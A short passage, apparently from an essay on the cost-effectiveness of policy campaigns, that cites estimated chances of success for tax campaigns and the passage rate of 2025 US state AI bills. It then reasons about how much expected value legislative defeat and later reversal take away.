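A campaign's chance of winning at all often matters more than either figure. Open Philanthropy gave the Indonesian campaign a 10% chance of success, and Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, put the chance for a similar tax in Mongolia at about 27%. According to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (12%) became law.

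Many of those bills were probably duplicates or had little support, so a serious campaign should have a better than 12% chance of passing its bill. But even if that chance were 50%, the campaign would lose half of its expected value to defeat in the legislature. Later reversal and dilution would take away about another 12%.
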